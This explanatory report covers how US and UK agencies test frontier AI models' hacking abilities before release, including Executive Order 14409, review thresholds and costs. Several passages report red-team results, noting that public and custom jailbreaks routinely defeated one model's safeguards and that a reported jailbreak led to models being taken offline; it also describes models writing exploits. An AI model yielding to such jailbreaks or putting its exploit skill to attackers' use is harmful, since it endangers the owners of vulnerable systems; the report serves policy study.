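# Government cyber evaluation of frontier AI models before release: who is reviewed, how access works, and what tests can miss

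## What is government cyber evaluation before release, and how did it begin?

In a pre-release government cyber evaluation, a state agency tests a new AI model's hacking ability before the public can use the model. The developer gives the model to a government team, which connects it to software tools, has it attack computer systems built for the test, and counts how many it breaks into.

OpenAI's o1 is an early case. Two government institutes, one American and one British, had access to the model for a limited period before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the American team's 40 publicly available hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model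 tested. OpenAI received the findings before the launch, and a summary became public about two weeks after it.

### The basic terms

When it came out, o1 was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can become able to hack even if its developer didn't train it for hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes that ability to the model's strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, every large improvement in a model's ordinary programming skill may also improve its hacking skill.

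In the more demanding tests, the model works as an agent. It receives a task and a set of tools, takes a step, gets the result and chooses the next step, until it succeeds or reaches a step limit. A chatbot that explains how a break-in works is much less worrying than a model that can carry one out this way.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a system, and an exploit is the working code or procedure that uses the flaw. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls and known for its security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash an OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities into one exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found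 thousands of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's own developers do not yet know about.

Finding the OpenBSD flaw takes the same work whether the finder wants to crash firewalls or repair them. Anthropic reported it to the maintainers, who fixed it, but a criminal with the same model could have kept it secret. This is what people in the field mean by "dual use", and it makes a high score on a hacking test hard to interpret. A government learns from the score that whoever gets the model will be able to do more, but not who should get it or how quickly repairs can reach the machines that need them.

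Developers try to prevent harmful uses with safeguards: they train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and check who holds them. A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets past these safeguards. Most of them work only for a closed model, which runs solely on systems its developer controls or authorises. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own machines. The developer then cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it.

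### Measuring ability, testing safeguards and approving a release

Public discussion of "government testing" tends to run together three activities that have little to do with one another.

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. A model that refuses a hacking task scores zero on it, even if it has the skill to complete it. Developers therefore frequently give the American testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In a safeguards test, the testers leave the protections on and try to defeat them.

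In autumn 2024, the American and British institutes tested both the cyber abilities and the safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its cyber abilities looked ordinary. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that it solved 32.5% of the American team's 40 challenges, slightly below the best comparison model's 35%. On a separate British set, it solved 36% of the tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American team's attempts. The British team, which also used its own jailbreaks, could routinely defeat the safeguards.

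The two halves of that result need to be read together, because how much poor safeguards matter depends on what the model can do. They are a modest problem on a model that solves a third of a set of public exercises, but would be a serious one on Mythos Preview. NIST also cautioned that developers have other ways to prevent misuse besides those the teams attacked, so the jailbreak results could not establish how risky the model was.

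Neither institute approved releases. The American agreements are voluntary. The testers report what they found and suggest improvements, and the developer decides what to do about them. Officials have not always made this clear. In April 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos Preview back "until our officials have figured everything out", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). That made it sound as if officials had to approve the release. Anthropic's own announcement gave a different reason, though both accounts may be true. The company had no plan for general release and wanted better safeguards before it offered models of that class widely.

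### Who does what

The American testing centre has had three names in about three years. It was set up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* describes the change as a tribute to the technology's promise. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

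The centre's name has changed more than its work. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties are to act as industry's main contact in the federal government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, giving priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI also assesses foreign models and looks for hidden backdoors in them. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a duty that fits poorly with the others because it makes the centre an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

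The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service. It breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, so it has hacking expertise that a civilian measurement agency lacks. NSA experts helped with the hacking tests of o1. The agency also belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 to pool testing expertise from across the government. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) lists the Energy Department and its national laboratories among the other members. The NSA's role grew much larger when Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 required it to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

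The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created in 2018, helps to protect federal systems and critical infrastructure such as power grids and water utilities, and warns their operators about flaws that attackers can use. CISA also lent experts to the o1 tests, but testing models is not its main business. It would be expected to turn a worrying test result into advice for a water company, for example, but it entered 2026 weakened. It had lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and one industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game" in the response to Mythos Preview. Some experts had doubted how well it protected infrastructure even before the cuts. Its position has since improved somewhat. By July 2026 CISA was using Mythos to look for bugs in government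 code, and the audits had found a large number, according to Reuters' sources as relayed in Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*.

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 so that one person in the White House would be responsible for cyber policy that cuts across agencies. The office does no testing itself. It has about 85 staff and no control over what other departments spend on cybersecurity. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, argues that a director's influence therefore depends largely on closeness to the president. He points out that in spring 2026 the push for action on AI hacking reportedly came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not from the director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross's office was already drafting an AI security framework in February,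 though, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026).

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does most of this work. It grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and became an institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In July 2026 the government moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

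The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation, not a regulator. It tests leading models before and after release, studies safeguards and publishes many of its findings. Before the move, it said it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The NSA's British counterparts have said they got access to Mythos Preview through AISI.

### From the first agreements to May 2026

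The American arrangement dates from 29 August 2024, when the AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind. Under each memorandum, the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and the two would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to give the companies feedback on safety improvements.

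The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within months. NIST called both sets of findings preliminary, and the British team's scores changed between them, even though it appears to have given both models the same 47 challenges. In the November results, no model in the comparison solved more than 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. In December, the best of those same models solved 46% and o1 solved 36%. By then the teams had adapted their agent designs because o1 had trouble using its tools, which may explain part of the increase. Chance may also have contributed. A ten-point gap between two models in late 2024 was therefore weak evidence of which was better at hacking.

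US politics then turned against this work, but the testing continued. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not by worrying about safety. On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. In the statement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI still kept most of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

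The politics reversed again when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. That same day, Bloomberg reported, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to make sure they were taking precautions. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major lenders that week for the same reason.

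Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview have a reasonable point. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without catastrophe. This is evidence against the most lurid forecasts, but weaker evidence against the claim that ability had risen sharply, because Anthropic was not alone in making that claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, ran its own tests and found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the test networks had no active defenders, so the result leaves open whether the model could get into a well-protected system.

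The episode also showed how haphazard the American government's access was. No rule determined who should see a dangerous model first, and each agency had whatever access it had managed to arrange. In February the Pentagon had moved to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over military uses of its models, and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The NSA, which is part of the same department, was using Mythos Preview anyway, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April. CAISI was reportedly testing the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April reported that CISA, whose job is to help banks and power plants defend themselves, had received a briefing but no access. Cairncross and the Treasury were still negotiating on behalf of the civilian agencies.

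On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under renegotiated terms, so five developers now had agreements with the centre. The new agreements cover evaluation before and after release and joint research, and they support testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes them as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had only just arrived, and the previous appointee had reportedly lasted four days.

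CAISI said in the same announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure shows that testing had become routine, but it appears to include evaluations done both before and after release. The announcement did not list the models or give the number of tests that concerned hacking.

Some in the White House wanted to go further. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, published that week, cited a New York Times report that officials were weighing a formal government role in vetting new models, and that some favoured giving the government a first look at models but no power to block their release. By 21 May a draft executive order was ready for signature. Trump called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, without warning Bessent or Cairncross. He reportedly did so at the urging of David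 Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to Frazier, Sacks warned that the order might slow American companies in their race with China and argued that the leading labs were already letting CAISI test their models.

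## Why would the review concern only a few developers?

By May 2026 five companies had agreed to let CAISI test their models. That is a small part of the field: Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records on AI development, has more than 3,700 models in its database. The argument for reviewing so few developers goes like this:

1. New and dangerous hacking abilities appear first in the most capable models.
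2. Very few companies can afford to train those models.
3. Governments have few people who can test them.
4. So a review that looks for new dangerous abilities needs to involve only those few companies.

The argument concerns abilities that no earlier model had. It gives no reason to think other developers' models are safe, and it gets weaker as more models gain those abilities. Its premises are roughly right today, but the exceptions affect which developers a government should review.

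### Do new abilities appear first at the top?

Mythos Preview is the best recent evidence that they do. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits, into a single score. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though anything from 3 to 13 months fits the data. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks later, was two or three months ahead.

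Other large developers were well behind. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attacks built by the security company Irregular, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished 29% of its runs. Meta's Muse Spark, which came out a day after Anthropic's announcement, finished none. A government that wanted early warning of this ability would have learned much more from testing Anthropic's model than Meta's.

The evidence that the newest models are ahead is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding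 flaws, and that Mythos Preview is better mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious. A review confined to the newest models would therefore have caught the jump in exploit writing, but some of the flaw-finding ability was probably already available in earlier models.

A result from the American consultancy Booz Allen is a bigger problem for the argument. In September 2026 the firm set 18 models to break into a corporate network unaided, and only Claude Mythos completed the task. The firm then gave the 15th-placed model an attack harness, which is software that organises a model's steps and tools, and that model matched Claude Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. If a cheap harness can make that much difference, a ranking of bare models is a poor guide to what attackers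 can do with them. A weaker form of the premise may still hold, because someone has to build the harness, and a good one might also help the top models do things nobody has seen before. But it holds only if testers give the leading models tools as good as the ones attackers will have.

### What it costs to be at the frontier

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its leading model in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

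The largest training runs are now far bigger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest compute estimate of any model, according to Our World in Data, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, some 28 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the same price per operation, training it would cost around a billion dollars. That figure is rough, because cheaper chips will have lowered the cost, while staff and failed experiments add to it.

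Spending on equipment gives firmer evidence. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That figure covers the whole company, including the cost of serving customers, so it isn't the price of a model, but it does show how much a company must be able to spend to compete. The seven models with the highest computation estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence probably reflects missing data, because about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading ones.

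Matching a leading model's abilities takes much less computation than reaching them first. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Eight months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which has almost the same score on Epoch AI's index of general ability and took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴, or about a seventh as many. Both estimates are uncertain, especially the one for GPT-5. Still, they fit the general pattern that the high cost of training limits who can reach an ability first much more than it limits who can match it later.

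### How many models can governments test?

The scarcity of testers is the least documented part of the argument. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly two a month since its first agreements, and probably only some of those were hacking tests of unreleased models. The centre also has no permanent basis in law, and bills to give it one had not passed by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Britain's institute has roughly 100 technical staff, who also have many duties besides hacking tests.

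Two reviews a month may be enough for a handful of developers that each release a few important models a year, but it is nowhere near enough for everyone who trains a large model. Governments could hire more people, so the staff shortage justifies setting priorities for now, but not leaving developers out permanently.

### Three ways to draw the line

A government that wants to review only a few developers needs a rule for choosing them. Existing rules are based on the computation that went into a model, the developer's revenue, or the model's measured ability.

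The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. As enacted in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Neither law requires developers to give government testers access to a model before release, so using either threshold to select models for such testing would be new.

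The European threshold covers a wide mix of developers and models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above it, from 12 developers. The developers included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also the French company Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco and Inflection, a small American startup. Two of the models, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, generate video and don't need a government cyber evaluation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to fall just under the threshold, although its general ability is close to GPT-5's.

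California's threshold of 10²⁶ was far more selective in mid-2025. Only two of those 33 models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above it, and the Opus 4 figure was speculative. These two were a poor match for the models best at hacking, and neither came from OpenAI. By late 2026 OpenAI had also crossed the threshold, with GPT-6 Astra estimated at more than nine times that level.

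Outsiders can't apply either rule with much confidence. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that an estimate labelled "speculative" could be about 31 times too high or too low. The estimate for GPT-5 has that label, so the true figure could be as low as 2 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold, or as high as 2 × 10²⁷, far above California's. A regulator that could demand records would not have this problem, but a voluntary scheme might.

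SB 53's second test is revenue. A developer over the computation threshold counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All developers over the computation threshold must publish some information about new frontier models and report serious incidents, but only the large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic, with annualised revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, far exceed $500 million, as do Google, Meta and Microsoft. The revenue test alone would cover thousands of companies that have never trained a model, so California applies it only to developers already over the computation threshold.

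This is a reasonable way to spare small companies some paperwork, but it would be a bad way to choose models for hacking tests. A startup can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything, and the lack of customers would not make that model less dangerous.

The most direct rule is to select models by measured ability, because ability is what worries a government. Executive Order 14409 does this with a classified threshold, which Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts with the EU's published criteria. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computation a model will need, but nobody knows what the model can do until someone has tested it. A government that reviews only models above an ability threshold therefore has to test some models that turn out to be below it, or trust developers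 to do that testing.

Such a test also needs the developer's cooperation. In the October 2026 update of its Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of 30 models, Booz Allen (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused its attack requests where the firm had no specially authorised account. Their attack scores are therefore poor evidence of what the models can do. Government testers would have less trouble with refusals if they used versions with reduced safeguards, but developers must agree to supply those versions.

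The obvious compromise is to use computation as a simple first filter and then test the models above the threshold. Testing would quickly rule out Sora. But the filter would miss a model like V4 Pro, which falls below the threshold, unless officials could also call in models that score well on public benchmarks.

### Counting developers on a public index

How many developers would be reviewed depends heavily on the capability threshold. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete. The counts below come from Epoch AI's scores for models released up to June 2026.

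| Cut-off | Developers with a model at or above it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| 155 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 3 |
| 150 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot | at least 7 |

The last figure is a minimum because the index leaves out models with too few benchmark results. DeepSeek and xAI also miss the lowest cut-off by about a point or less, well within the margin of error. A reasonable person could count two or nine frontier developers in June 2026.

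According to Axios, the White House briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in spring 2026 on its early plans for vetting models. Those happen to be the companies in the middle row. The five companies with CAISI agreements don't match any row. Microsoft had no model above 150, and xAI's best score was just under 149. Meta's Muse Spark scored almost 155, but Meta had no agreement in the May announcement. Tom's Hardware nevertheless wrote that every major American frontier lab was now taking part. The other developers in the bottom row are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over them.

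A general index is also an imprecise way to choose whose models to test for hacking ability. Muse Spark was close to Google's best model on general ability but finished none of the attacks in CyScenarioBench. Gemini 3 Pro, which also scored above 150, finished none either. A cut-off of 150 would therefore have brought in at least one developer, Meta, whose model showed little sign of hacking ability. A cut-off could also miss a model that is good at hacking, since a model built specially for one kind of work can be very good at it and still get a low general score.

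### What happens to the line over time

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though the 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the European threshold. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the European threshold by mid-2025, so the forecast implies roughly 70 to 270 new ones in three and a half years. That is about two to six a month, while CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month in total.

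The number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models. OpenAI alone released more than a dozen of the models on Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and April 2026. But a fixed threshold on ability, like one on computation, will still cover more developers over time. At a cut-off of 160, only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified in June 2026. By October Google did as well, with Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on hacking is now where the leading closed models were six or seven months earlier. A threshold that covers two companies at first may cover developers in several countries within a year.

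The alternative is a threshold that rises as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also examined a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. By the median forecast, that rule would bring in only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. CAISI could review that many at its present pace.

The price of a moving line is that it stops covering abilities that were alarming when they were new. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that a government had decided to review any model within 5 points of the best one. In June 2026 the line would have been at about 156, which would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November,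 and the line would have gone up to 169. A new model with Gemini 4 Argon's 166 would now go unreviewed, even though it would beat every model in the June table. (Epoch AI revised its statistical method in November, so the comparison is approximate.)

The older ability is as dangerous as it was, except that defenders have had some months to fix the flaws it can exploit. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast they work. It may well be enough for a bank with a large security team, but it probably isn't for a small water company.

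The older ability also becomes much cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest model that could reach the score at each date. In early 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could get 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

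If hacking followed the same trend, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. Those figures are for running models. Training frontier models is getting more expensive. Since 2010, each year's notable models have on average taken about 4.3 times as much computation to train as those of the year before. So the number of companies that can develop new abilities stays small, even as existing abilities quickly become affordable to many more people.

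The 13-fold figure is an average, and it may not apply to hacking. Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A newly discovered kind of attack might therefore become cheap sooner than the simple calculation suggests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would bring the $10,000 job down to between $100 and $400 after two years, a price almost any criminal could still afford.

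Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies lose money and that investors are in effect subsidising the low prices. He may be right that this makes the technology look better than it is, but an attacker still pays the subsidised price for as long as the subsidy lasts. Another commenter argued that real work costs more than a benchmark question because someone has to deal with retries and check the results. This seems a better reason to doubt the $59 figure, since an attack on a real network can fail in many more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

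Even so, the trend makes it worth testing frontier models with a generous computing budget. An attack that only the best model can manage today, at $10,000 a try, may within two years be possible with a small, cheap model for the price of a dinner. If the threshold for review rises with the frontier, that smaller model would probably not be reviewed.

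## What did the US executive order of June 2026 set up?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he called off the first signing ceremony. Most of the order is about defence. For instance, it tells agencies to secure their own systems faster and to help rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools. Only Section 3, at fewer than 400 words, deals with testing new models.

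Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to write the rules of the review. The agencies did so, but the White House has not published the rules. The order's text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is therefore still the best public evidence of how the review should work.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security share the job. Defense acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of CISA. All three departments must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of NIST. CAISI had been testing unreleased models since 2024, but the order does not mention it.

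### The benchmark, the threshold and the NSA director

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The rest of the section applies only to these models. The word "maintain" suggests that the agencies can change the tests, and perhaps the threshold, as models improve.

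It is not entirely clear what the order empowers the NSA director to decide. The sentence granting the power begins "Such a determination" and follows a sentence about where to set the threshold. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and nobody in particular decides whether a given model has reached it. The American law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the clause as covering individual models too, which is probably right because the order assigns that decision to no one else.

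Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. None of them has a veto. NIST helps to design the system but is not among those the director must consult. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian standards body, so the process will probably run as a classified intelligence function, without the public consultation usual for a new regulation.

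The practical reason for choosing the NSA is its hacking expertise. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models, which seems to underrate CAISI slightly.

Section 3(a) also provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered but not which tests it passed.

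### What a developer can do

Section 3(b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework together with developers. It would let a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, which would be organisations such as power companies or banks.

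Access, the second item, is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers have reason to want these because an unreleased model may be the most valuable thing a company owns, and a thief who copied its weights could run it without any safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target.

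The requirement about use may be the hardest to write, because a model good at finding unknown flaws would also help the NSA attack foreign networks. The order does not rule out the agency using a model for its own operations during the test window, and it leaves appropriate uses to be defined in the framework. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. A developer would want to know whether it was providing a model only for testing or also for the agencies' own use.

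### Thirty days before what?

News reports often get the 30 days wrong. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), for example, describes access for up to 30 days before release "to the general public". In the order, the period runs up to the release to other trusted partners, which may come long before the public release. (The word "other" implies that the government is itself one of the trusted partners.)

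Partners can get access to a model well before its general release, as happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to its first partners in April 2026. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, the company announced that it was expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The model still wasn't on general release. If the order had been in force that spring, the government's period would have ended in early April, at least eight weeks before the public could use the model.

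Section 3 does not require any interval between releasing a model to partners and releasing it to the public, so a developer could do one the day after the other. It is also unclear what the 30 days would mean for a developer that skips the partner stage.

The order provides for access for "a period of up to 30 days" and sets no minimum, so a single week would comply. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman considers the cut to 30 days the most important change in the final version and describes it as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

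### The clause on licensing

People call the review voluntary because of Section 3(c). It bars anyone from reading Section 3 as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit system for developing, publishing or releasing new AI models.

This only stops officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for compulsory licensing. Congress could still create such a system, and Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Wilson Sonsini gives two examples. The government could place export controls on a covered model, which the firm considers a strong candidate for them. The president can also demand information from companies about commercial technology that matters to national security, as the Biden administration did with AI developers under the Defense Production Act.

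### Following one model through the process

Suppose an American company called Alder is training a model called Juniper. In early August, Alder's own tests suggest that Juniper is unusually good at writing exploits. The company plans to give it to twenty banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November.

Alder first has to decide whether to ask the government if Juniper is covered. It can't tell on its own, because the threshold is classified and the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Suppose it asks on 15 August. The order doesn't explain how officials would decide. It provides for access to covered models, but officials presumably need some access to Juniper to find out whether it is covered. They could rely on Alder's own test results, or Alder could give them temporary access to an early version.

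The order sets no deadline for the answer either. If the answer arrives on 20 September, the banks and power companies are due to get the model only 11 days later. Under the order, Alder could either postpone that release or give the government just those 11 days.

Suppose Juniper is judged to be covered and Alder thinks this is a mistake. The order contains no appeal procedure. Under Section 5(c), which is standard wording in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Alder may not even see the evidence. Its one real remedy is to leave the process, which is voluntary.

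But leaving would not necessarily remove the label. The government would still believe that Juniper had passed its threshold, and could still consider export controls. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Alder not to ask at all. This is a weakness in the design, because the developers of the models the government most wants to hear about have the most to lose by asking.

Suppose Alder stays, and the testers find that Juniper can take over a simulated power grid without human help. Section 3 doesn't specify what should happen next. It gives officials no power to delay the release or demand better safeguards, and it doesn't require them to explain the problem to Alder.

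The order does offer help for defenders. Officials can work with Alder to choose partners whose systems most need protection. Under Section 2, CISA is to help agencies and critical infrastructure operators get access to covered models where appropriate. The section also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Defenders are meant to use their head start to fix the vulnerabilities Juniper can exploit. That could work, but Alder chose a one-month head start before anyone had tested the model. Section 3 does not prevent Alder from releasing Juniper to everyone on 1 November.

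### What the administration did in June

The administration was intervening in releases before the framework existed. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*.

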